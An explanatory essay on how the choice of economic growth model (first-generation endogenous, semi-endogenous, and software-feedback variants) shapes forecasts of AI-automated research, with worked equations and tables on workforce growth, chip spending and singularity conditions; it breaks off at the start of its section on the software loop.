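# How the Choice of Growth Model Shapes Forecasts of AI-Automated Research

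## How growth models describe research, and what copyable researchers change

A growth model is a small set of equations that economists use to explain why output per person rises over decades. Since about 1990, many of these models have treated better technology as the main cause of growth, and research as the source of better technology. That has made them the usual tool for studying what happens to the pace of progress once AI systems can do research and a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can hold.

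Given the same supply of AI researchers, one growth model predicts a surge of progress that fades, another a permanently higher growth rate, and another a singularity, meaning that technology reaches infinity at a finite date. The disagreement among economists predates the interest in AI. During the twentieth century the number of researchers rose many times over while economic growth stayed roughly constant, and economists have never settled why. Their main explanations fit much the same history, but they lead to different forecasts when the research workforce starts to grow far faster than any human workforce has.

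### Ideas, researchers and the equation that connects them

All of these models start from the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. Jones credits the insight to Paul Romer, whose 1990 growth model contributed to his 2018 Nobel Prize.

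Because ideas are non-rival, a firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory with the same machines and number of workers, without inventing the product again. Doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, so doubling them and improving the design must more than double it. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per worker but on the total stock of ideas. A larger population does not dilute that stock, and it contains more people who might add to it.

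Researchers, on the other hand, are rival. An hour that a chemist spends on batteries is an hour not spent on vaccines. So the supply of research work limits how fast the shared stock of ideas can grow, and the models express this limit in a single equation, the idea production function:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. R is research effort, the total quantity of research work under way, whether people or machines do it. The constant δ only sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is usually the more convenient form:

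Ȧ/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research, or how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

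The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can sustain, and if β = 0, past progress doesn't affect that rate. Some papers instead use φ = 1−β, which describes how past progress affects the absolute amount that researchers add to technology each year. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers add more each year in absolute terms, but less as a percentage. If β is above 1, even the absolute additions shrink.

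Many results depend on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, called the returns ratio. If technology grows at a steady rate g, solving the equation for A gives A = (δ/g)^(1/β) R^(λ/β), so every doubling of research effort eventually comes with r doublings of technology. If r is 1/3, doubling technology takes three doublings of research effort, while if r is 2, one doubling of research effort quadruples technology.

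### More researchers, steady growth

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) compares the number of researchers with economic growth over time. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost one million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Yet US output per person grew by 1.81 percent a year between 1880 and 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year between 1929 and 1987. An economist in 1929 who extended the trend line would have overestimated output per person in 1987 by no more than about 5 percent.

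Growth rates vary from year to year, so averages like these are imprecise. Jones could not rule out that the growth rate rose by as much as 1.88 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987. But that would only have doubled the growth rate, while research effort grew more than fivefold within the later period alone. Ideas also cross borders, so the number of researchers in one country is a poor guide to that country's growth. Pooling countries does not remove the discrepancy, because research effort rose in all four countries Jones examined, which also included France and Germany, and productivity growth rose in none of them. The gap is wider over a longer period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every sixteen years.

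The models that Jones was testing, including Romer's, set β = 0. In these first-generation fully endogenous models, the growth rate in the equation depends only on the size of the research workforce, so a constant workforce sustains constant growth and a larger one raises the rate. "Endogenous" means that the growth rate results from choices inside the model, such as how many people go into research. These models fit the historical record only if something else reduced productivity at just the rate needed to offset the growth of research, an explanation that Jones found "intellectually unpleasant".

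In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones proposed his own answer, which became the semi-endogenous model. In this model β is above 0, so each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, and a growing workforce has only kept the growth rate steady. Lasting growth therefore requires a workforce that keeps growing, which for human researchers ultimately means a growing population.

Another group of economists kept the assumption that a constant workforce can sustain growth, but changed what the additional researchers do. In their second-generation fully endogenous models, a bigger economy develops more kinds of products. Research spreads across them, so the effort behind each product and the rate at which it improves stay about the same. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) gave an early example. Trammell calls this family "second-wave", and Jones's 2021 paper counts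 it as a third generation.

Jones (1998) pointed out in *Growth* that Young's title is a little misleading. In all these models, a larger economy has higher income per person because it finds or uses more ideas. The models differ on whether size raises the growth rate of income or only its level. That difference has been hard to see in a century of steadily expanding human research, but it becomes very large if research effort grows tenfold in a few years.

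### Researchers made of hardware and software

For most of history, the number of people who could have ideas grew with output. More food supported more people, who found more ideas, which led to more food. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population over the last million years.

That loop no longer operates in rich countries. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020, according to the United Nations figures in Jones's 2021 paper, but a stable population needs slightly more than two. Countries can still move more people into research, because the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers by Jones's estimate, or one or two in every thousand people. But the share cannot pass 100 percent, and better schooling has a similar limit. If a year of education makes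 a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of it make a researcher much more productive, but that is a one-time gain. Indefinite growth would require schooling to keep getting longer.

AI researchers escape these limits because a trained AI model is a computer file, a non-rival idea that costs next to nothing to copy. Running a copy takes chips, which are rival. The effective AI workforce, the number of researcher-equivalents that AI supplies, is therefore the quantity of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software efficiency here means how much research a given amount of hardware yields. If a company triples its hardware while its software becomes twice as efficient, its AI workforce grows sixfold.

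The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) estimates that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The calculation uses a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 computations per second, and assumes AI software as capable and efficient as a brain. The chips' total computing capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. The paper also cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has tended to halve each year. If both trends continued, the potential virtual workforce would grow about 4.6-fold a year, whereas the number of human researchers has grown about 4 percent a year.

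Both factors can also respond to the workforce's results. A richer economy buys more chips, though it does not have more children, so output feeds back into research through investment. The other route is the software loop, in which AI research makes software more efficient, so existing hardware can run a larger AI workforce. Papers that model this loop use A for software efficiency. A then affects the idea production function in two ways. It speeds up research by enlarging R, and slows it down through β as the easy improvements run out. Which effect is larger depends on λ and β.

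Calculating a headcount by multiplying hardware by efficiency assumes that enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, taken literally, this implies some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. The paper separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks. Under this distinction, only efficiency works like population growth. The objection is fair, and it applies most strongly to estimates that start from today's systems. The brain comparison avoids it by making the large assumption that AI has human-level ability from the start.

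Research uses inputs besides researchers. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names computing power for experiments and data for training. Either could become a bottleneck, an input that others cannot replace, so its slow growth would hold back the whole process however many virtual researchers there are.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

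In growth theory, "exponential" means growing at a constant percentage rate, though people often use the word for anything fast. The forecasts differ mainly in whether they predict a rising growth rate, which would make growth faster than exponential.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is also constant. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising without limit. Under double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but the quantity is still finite at any given date. Hyperbolic growth follows the equation Ȧ = kA^m with m above 1, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. (Ord calls this exponent r, which is different from the returns ratio λ/β.) With m below 1, the same equation gives growth whose percentage rate keeps falling, as when a fixed group of researchers faces ideas that get harder to find.

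All three paths in the table below start at a level of 1 with a growth rate of 10 percent a year. The rate stays constant on the exponential path, grows by 10 percent a year on the double-exponential path, and is proportional to the level reached on the hyperbolic path (m = 2). All rates compound continuously.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
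| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 20.1 | 194 million | – |

The hyperbolic path doubles first in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to ten years, at which point the path becomes infinite. Yet after five years it is less than 5 percent ahead of the double-exponential path, so anyone living through that early period would have trouble telling from the data which path they were on.

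No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one to. If a model reaches a singularity at some date, something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, must slow growth before then. A hyperbola can still describe growth well for a long time before that happens. Ord also points out that the usual equation, which raises A to a power, cannot produce double-exponential growth, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it ends in a singularity. A slightly different equation, Ȧ = A log A, does produce double-exponential growth and has no singularity. Some of the singularities in the literature may therefore result more from a convenient choice of formula than from anything known about research.

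The phrase "explosive growth" is also confusing because writers use it in two senses. The first is economic growth above a threshold, usually 30 percent a year, at which output doubles about every 2.6 years. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports a forecast of this kind by Tom Davidson, who in 2021 gave a better than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100. The second is growth that is faster than exponential.

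A high growth rate and a rising growth rate don't imply each other. An economy that grows by 30 percent every year is on an ordinary exponential path. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar economy, in which machines can do all the work but land, in fixed supply, earns 5 percent of income. Its growth stays exponential, but at more than ten times the old rate. An economy that grows by 2 percent now, with the rate rising by 2 percent a year, is super-exponential from the start but needs about 135 years to reach 30 percent.

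"Intelligence explosion" is just as ambiguous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Many models of the software loop track efficiency, A, rather than intelligence, and as Ord remarks, the supply of labour is what explodes in them.

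## First-generation fully endogenous models: growth accelerates at once

When β = 0, the level of technology drops out of the right-hand side of the idea production function:

Ȧ/A = δ R^λ

A given group of researchers then adds the same percentage to technology every year, however advanced technology already is. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) presents the best-known model of this kind, which also sets λ = 1.

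Romer measured research effort by human capital, meaning years of education and training, rather than by the number of researchers. In his model, an engineer today supplies the same effort as an equally schooled engineer a century ago, but invents more because there are another century of solved design problems to build on. Romer assumed that an engineer's productivity in research grows in exact proportion to the stock of designs, which stops the percentage growth rate from falling. He wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. He chose the assumption partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

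In Romer's model, the limited supply of human capital keeps growth from accelerating. Romer contrasts a design, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, with a person's ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. Human capital must therefore approach an upper bound eventually, and Romer held it fixed. AI makes research skill much more like a design, so human capital could become the quantity that changes fastest.

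### Three ways to add AI researchers

Suppose that technology grows by 2 percent a year at the outset, that λ = 1, and that growth compounds continuously.

The simplest change is a one-off rise in the number of researchers. Multiplying the workforce by m multiplies the growth rate by m^λ. If λ = 1, ten times as many researchers raises growth from 2 to 20 percent a year, and technology doubles every three and a half years instead of every thirty-five. If λ = 0.5, the new rate is 6.3 percent. In both cases the rate jumps once and then stays constant, so growth is exponential before and after. Output grows at the same rate as technology in Romer's model, so reaching the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth would take fifteen times as many researchers if λ = 1.

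If the workforce instead grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology itself grows exponentially:

g(t) = g₀ e^(λnt)

This is double-exponential growth. If n is 4 percent, about the historical rate for human researchers, technology's growth rate doubles roughly every 17 years. The trends that Trammell and Korinek report for chips and software would expand the potential AI workforce 4.6-fold a year. If all research effort grew that fast, technology's growth rate would rise from 2 percent to 9 percent after one year, 42 percent after two and 195 percent after three. Technology would reach 3.5 times its starting level after three years and about 350 times after four.

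The third possibility is feedback, where better technology enlarges the workforce. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^λ, so whenever technology grows at rate g, the growth rate rises at rate λg. In symbols, ġ = λg², and the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − λg₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(λg₀), when both the growth rate and the level of technology become infinite. With g₀ = 2 percent, that takes 50 years if λ = 1 and 100 years if λ = 0.5.

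The table gives technology's growth rate, in percent a year, in all three cases.

| Year | Ten times the researchers, then constant | Workforce growing 4 percent a year | Workforce proportional to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 45 | 20 | 12.1 | 20 |
| 49 | 20 | 14.2 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 14.8 | infinite |

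The feedback path is the only one of the three that ends in a singularity, but it is the slowest for almost forty years. Its workforce grows only as fast as technology, which is 2 percent a year at the start. By year 45, technology has reached ten times its original level, so the workforce is also ten times larger and growth has risen to 20 percent a year. The singularity comes five years later. An economy that begins with both the feedback and ten times the researchers starts at 20 percent growth and reaches its singularity in 5 years instead of 50.

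Aghion, Jones and Jones solve the same kind of equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to distinguish two things people call a singularity. The steadily expanding workforce above produces a "Type I" explosion, which never reaches infinity, and the feedback case produces a "Type II" explosion, which does. They read the futurist Ray Kurzweil as expecting the first and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as expecting the second.

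They also check whether the result holds when the research workforce must be built from savings. In their model, machines do all the research, people still produce the goods, and the economy invests a fixed share of output in more machines. With β = 0, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the stock of machines, K, while the growth rate of machines is proportional to A/K. Ideas and machines cannot keep growing at the same rate, because A/K would then be constant and machines would grow at a constant rate, while the growing stock of machines would keep raising the growth rate of ideas. Ideas must therefore outgrow machines. Multiplying the two growth rates gives something proportional to A, so the growth rate of ideas, the larger of the two, rises at least as fast as the square root of A. This feedback is weaker than in the table but still strong enough to produce a singularity.

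An "immediate explosion" in a first-generation model can only mean that growth starts accelerating at once, because infinite growth can still be decades away even with β = 0. Any λ above zero is enough to start the acceleration. In the semi-endogenous model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, growth explodes only if the feedback loops overcome diminishing returns.

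### Good's missing premise

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned it.

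Good's premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, the next improvement is 5 percent, the one after that is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the original. An explosion also requires that the percentage gains not shrink too quickly. Setting β = 0 is the strongest form of this premise, because the same research effort then produces the same percentage gain at every level of capability. A weaker premise would be enough, but Good's argument contains neither.

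An earlier version shows the optimism about costs more clearly. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one to match a human baby at many times the expense. A baby Newton would take only "a further small percentage increase in cost". Researchers would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Diminishing returns hardly matter if the step from an ordinary mind to Newton's costs so little, but that estimate is a guess about engineering.

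Ord describes a more explicit calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose AI researchers keep computing speeds doubling, and each doubling makes them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, ending in a singularity after four years. This is the feedback case above with λ = 1 and β = 0. Ord points out that real chip progress has needed more and more labour to keep going.

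Aghion and colleagues explain the difficulty with a fishing analogy. AI may be a better fisherman, but it "wouldn't change what is in the pond". If good ideas are running out, they are running out for machines too, including ideas for improving the machines.

### When people were the feedback

Something like the feedback case may already have happened, with humans in place of AI. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from an equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, in which population stands in for research effort. He adds the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per person returns to a fixed level. If land earns a third of income, doubling technology supports eight times as many people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself.

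The estimates in Kremer's data fit this surprisingly well. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, the world's population rose about 750-fold, from about 4 million to about 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045 percent to 2 percent. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of land area, with the Old World most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. There are only five regions, and the ancient population figures are rough, but both kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile with the idea that the speed of technological progress is unrelated to population.

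In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the population curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth slowed after the 1960s. Kremer's explanation is that population can grow only so fast. Once technology improved faster than that, income per person rose and richer families had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth.

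AI could restore that link through investment in chips and through the software loop. This is probably the best reason to take the feedback case seriously, but it is a much weaker reason to believe that β = 0. Kremer shows that population growth would still have accelerated if each invention added a constant absolute amount to technology (β = 1). When he combines the long history with modern growth rates, he gets λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5.

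### The acceleration that did not happen

The main objection to the model is that it does not fit the growth record of the twentieth century. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, roughly a 36-fold increase. With λ = 1 and β = 0, a growth rate of 2 percent in 1930 should have passed 70 percent by 2015. The problem does not appear in Romer's own version because it holds human capital fixed, although he remarked that both human capital and the share of it in research were surely higher than ever before.

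A defender can keep β = 0 and reconcile the model with history by making λ small. Jones's statistics could not rule out that the growth rate had doubled over his period, so suppose that it also doubled between 1930 and 2015. A 36-fold increase in researchers would then have doubled the growth rate, which puts λ at about 0.19. But that λ also makes the model's forecasts much less dramatic. Ten times the researchers raises growth from 2 percent to only 3.1 percent, and the feedback singularity is about 260 years away instead of 50.

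Kremer offers a different defence. He notes that economic growth did speed up over the very long run, and that its stability after the Second World War could reflect temporary factors, poor measurement of technology, or some physical input replacing invention as the main constraint. Any of these is possible, but Jones's objection applies to all of them, since the offset would have to match the growth of research for decades.

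### Could β be near zero for AI software?

An economy-wide average is weak evidence about any one field, and AI software is a young field. β might also be lower for AI researchers than for human ones. Aghion and colleagues mention the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a scientist must learn before contributing anything new. An AI that can absorb far more of the existing literature may escape this burden. Trammell and Korinek describe a related model in which ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations of earlier ideas at once. Neither argument helps if ideas are getting harder to find because fewer are left to discover.

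Estimates of β for human research vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) collects three, which in the notation used here are 3.1, 0.02, and a range from −0.24 to −0.02. A negative value would mean that progress makes further percentage gains easier. The low estimates support the first-generation model less than they appear to. The estimate of 0.02 comes from a model that spreads research across a growing variety of products, so more researchers need not mean faster growth. The study with the negative values still found that aggregate research productivity had declined, which it attributed to problems in how firms and universities organise research.

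AI software also has a small version of the twentieth-century problem. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. The number of AI researchers grew greatly over that period. If β were zero and λ close to 1, the annual improvement should have grown with the number of researchers. An average over more than a decade can hide some acceleration, but probably not that much.

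The first-generation model is still a good approximation over a limited range if β is small but not exactly zero. With a fixed workforce and β = 0.1, software efficiency has to double ten times before its growth rate halves. In the worked example with the tenfold workforce and feedback, the same β would delay the singularity from 5 years to about 5.6.

The timescales for software would be much shorter. If efficiency doubles every year, it grows at a continuous rate of 69 percent. With β = 0, λ = 1 and an AI workforce that only matches the current human one, the formula then predicts a singularity in about 1.4 years. With ten times the workforce, it would be less than eight weeks away. Ord thinks one cycle of many of these feedback loops could take months or years, so the formula would stop holding well before the predicted singularity.

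## Semi-endogenous models: growth follows the expansion of the AI workforce

In a semi-endogenous model β is above 0, so the level of technology stays in the equation:

Ȧ/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

To see what this does to a forecast, it helps to start with an AI workforce that grows from outside the model, as if investors bought chips on a fixed schedule whatever the research achieved. (A workforce that its own research enlarges can behave very differently.)

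### The long-run growth rate

Suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate n, and call technology's growth rate g. Then R^λ grows at rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg. The growth rate of technology is the product of the two, so it changes at the rate

ġ/g = λn − βg

When g is low, the expanding workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of research, and growth speeds up. When g is high, research gets harder faster than the workforce expands, and growth slows down. It stops changing only when λn = βg, which gives the long-run growth rate:

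g* = (λ/β) n

With λ = 1 and β = 3, a workforce that grows by 6 percent a year sustains technology growth of 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek use the same ratio of one third for the economy as a whole. Research effort has historically grown somewhat more slowly than 6 percent, but this figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

In the long run, the size of the workforce affects the level of technology, which is proportional to R^(λ/β), but not its growth rate. If one economy has ten times as many researchers as another, and both workforces grow by 6 percent a year, both economies grow by 2 percent a year, but the larger one has 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times the technology.

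*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* integrates the equation into a form that makes this easier to see:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

Technology raised to the power β rises in proportion to the total research ever done, discounted for duplication. With β = 3, doubling technology takes eight times the accumulated research. A constant workforce adds the same amount of research each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, so technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. Sustaining a steady growth rate requires a workforce that keeps growing.

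### A one-off tenfold increase

Suppose an economy is on its long-run path, with 2 percent growth, λ = 1 and β = 3. AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, after which effort resumes growing by 6 percent a year. All rates here compound continuously.

| Years after the jump | Technology growth (percent a year) | Technology relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 13 | 1.15 |
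| 2 | 9.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.12 |
| Long run | 2.0 | 2.15 |

The initial jump to 20 percent is the same as in a first-generation model with λ = 1. Growth would keep rising in that model as the workforce expanded, but in the semi-endogenous model it halves in two years. This is because technology that improves by 20 percent a year makes research harder at a rate of 60 percent a year, while the workforce grows at only 6 percent.

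The eventual gain of 2.15 times equals about 38 years of growth at 2 percent, which is also how long the old workforce would have taken to grow tenfold at 6 percent a year. So the jump eventually puts the economy about 38 years ahead of its old path, and growth then continues at the old rate.

This depends on the workforce continuing to grow after the jump. If it stays fixed at ten times its original size, growth drops below 2 percent after 15 years, and after about 60 years technology is less advanced than it would have been if the original workforce had kept growing without the jump.

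The eventual gain depends only on the ratio λ/β, but the path of growth depends on each parameter separately. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the ratio is still one third and technology still ends up 2.15 times higher, but growth jumps only to 6.3 percent and fades more slowly.

### Ten million virtual researchers

The tenfold increase is a made-up number, but Trammell and Korinek estimate how large an AI workforce the existing hardware could support. They divide the computing power of Nvidia's chips in early 2026 by that of a brain and get 10 million virtual researchers. One of those two inputs is much more reliable than the other.

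The chip number is fairly reliable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that working Nvidia data-centre chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^21 operations per second around the end of 2024, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10^21. Its database of known data centres covered only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, so Epoch scaled up the total using the company's reported revenue, then subtracted chips that had probably failed. Another year or so of growth at 2.3-fold a year brings the total to about 10^22, or 10 million times 10^15.

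The estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a brain is much less certain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms and deriving upper limits from its energy use. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match human performance, that 10^13 to 10^17 is a plausible range, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Dividing 10^22 by the ends of the plausible range gives between 100,000 and a billion virtual researchers.

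Carlsmith also sets two conditions: someone has to create the right software, which may be very hard, and the computers need enough memory and bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a more recent estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier AI agent at once. One copy may not be worth one researcher, but memory does not seem to limit the number to far below 10 million. Another Epoch AI calculation gives about 7 million "digital workers" on the hardware of a single company such as OpenAI, counting only tasks that AI can already do. Its 90 percent confidence interval is 400,000 to around 300 million.

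Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Nvidia and other chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low (8-bit) precision, so if that precision is good enough, those chips would equal about 40 million brains by the same method. However, most chips do other work, such as answering users' questions or ranking social media posts, and companies would not move all of them to research.

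This large uncertainty about the size of the workforce matters less because the hardware is growing so fast. If a virtual researcher needs a hundred times more computing power than assumed, a stock of chips that doubles every ten months makes up the difference in about five and a half years.

### A workforce that doubles every ten months

Suppose now that total research effort starts at today's level and doubles every ten months, the pace that Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips. This counts only hardware growth, not better software. Epoch AI reports a similar pace in more recent data. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. That is down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, and growth may be slowing further, though the evidence is not statistically significant.

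Doubling every ten months is a continuous growth rate of 83 percent a year. Dividing by three gives a long-run growth rate for technology of about 28 percent. The economy approaches this rate along the path

g(t) = g* / (1 + (g*/g₀ − 1) e^(−λnt))

where g₀ is the initial 2 percent.

| Year | Research effort (today = 1) | Technology growth (percent a year) | Technology (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
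| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 64 | 23 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 28 | 6.67 |

With β = 0, the same workforce would give growth of 24 percent after three years and 128 percent after five, and the rate would keep doubling every ten months. With β = 3, growth levels off at a continuous rate of 28 percent, equivalent to 32 percent annual growth, and never produces a singularity. If output grows in step with technology, the economy still passes the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth after about six and a half years.

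Starting with a smaller AI workforce only delays this. Suppose companies assign a tenth of the 10 million potential AI researchers to research, alongside 10 million human researchers whose number grows by 6 percent a year. At first the AI systems have little effect, and growth is still below 4 percent after three years. It then reaches about 9 percent after five years and 26 percent after ten. The long-run rate is still 28 percent, because nearly all researchers are eventually AI systems, whose number doubles every ten months.

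The long-run rate is more sensitive to λ/β. With a ratio of one sixth instead of one third, the same expansion of hardware leads to long-run growth of 14 percent instead of 28. As with the one-off increase, λ also affects the timing. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the ratio is still one third and growth follows the same path, but it takes twice as long, reaching 23 percent after ten years instead of five.

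### Paying for the chips

Doubling every ten months multiplies the hardware about 4,000-fold in ten years. Better chips can supply only part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that average computing performance per dollar of chip spending has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, spending must also rise by about 54 percent a year for the hardware to double every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year).

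It has recently risen even faster than that, but from a small base. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. At 54 percent a year, spending would reach a tenth of today's world output in about six years and all of it in about eleven. Growth in spending would have to slow before then unless output grew much faster.

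Chip spending has some room to rise before this limit binds. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2 percent of US output in 2024, so a boom in automated research could draw in much more. But chips' share of output can't rise forever. Raising it from 1 percent to 10 percent multiplies chip purchases by ten only once. Like the one-off increase above, this produces a temporary surge in growth and a permanently higher level of technology.

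Once the share of output spent on chips stops rising, that spending can grow only as fast as output. Suppose output were already growing at 28 percent, the rate the ten-month doubling is supposed to produce, and chips kept improving at 49 percent a year (40 percent in continuous terms). Hardware would then grow at 68 percent, still short of the 83 percent the path requires. Either chips would have to improve faster than they have so far, or growth would settle at a lower rate. If output and spending stayed flat, better chips alone would let hardware grow at 40 percent, which supports long-run technology growth of about 13 percent. Even that assumes chip designers can keep up their pace, although further improvements get harder in the semi-endogenous model.

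The slowdown could come well before chips absorb a tenth of world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, after which further spending growth would need outside money or much higher revenue. Construction also takes time. Epoch AI estimates lead times of one to two years for a large data centre, two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory.

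Suppose the hardware doubles every ten months for five years and then stops growing. Technology growth peaks at 23 percent and falls to about 5 percent over the following five years. By year ten, technology is 2.9 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times on the old path. The economy has made more than fifty years of ordinary progress in ten years, without a singularity and with hardware growing for only five of them.

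In a semi-endogenous model with weak feedback, such a surge must eventually fade, because building chips takes human workers. Trammell and Korinek point out that as long as production needs human workers, growth in the very long run requires a growing supply of them. But they also think the surge might not stay temporary in practice. Machines that can do all production work seem possible in principle, and doing several decades' worth of research in one decade would bring them closer. If such machines arrived before the surge faded, the supply of human workers would no longer limit how many chips the economy could build.

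## When AI research enlarges its own workforce: the conditions for a singularity

New chips take money and years to build, but a company can run better software on its existing chips almost as soon as its researchers write it. Once AI systems do that research, better software lets the same chips do more research, which can improve the software further. With this feedback, a semi-endogenous model that levels off when hardware grows on a fixed schedule can reach a singularity without any new hardware.

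### The software loop on fixed hardware

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the amount of computing hardware that a company devotes to AI research. Research effort is then R = CA. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

Ȧ/A = δ (CA)^λ A^(−β) = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only the last factor changes. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further gains harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

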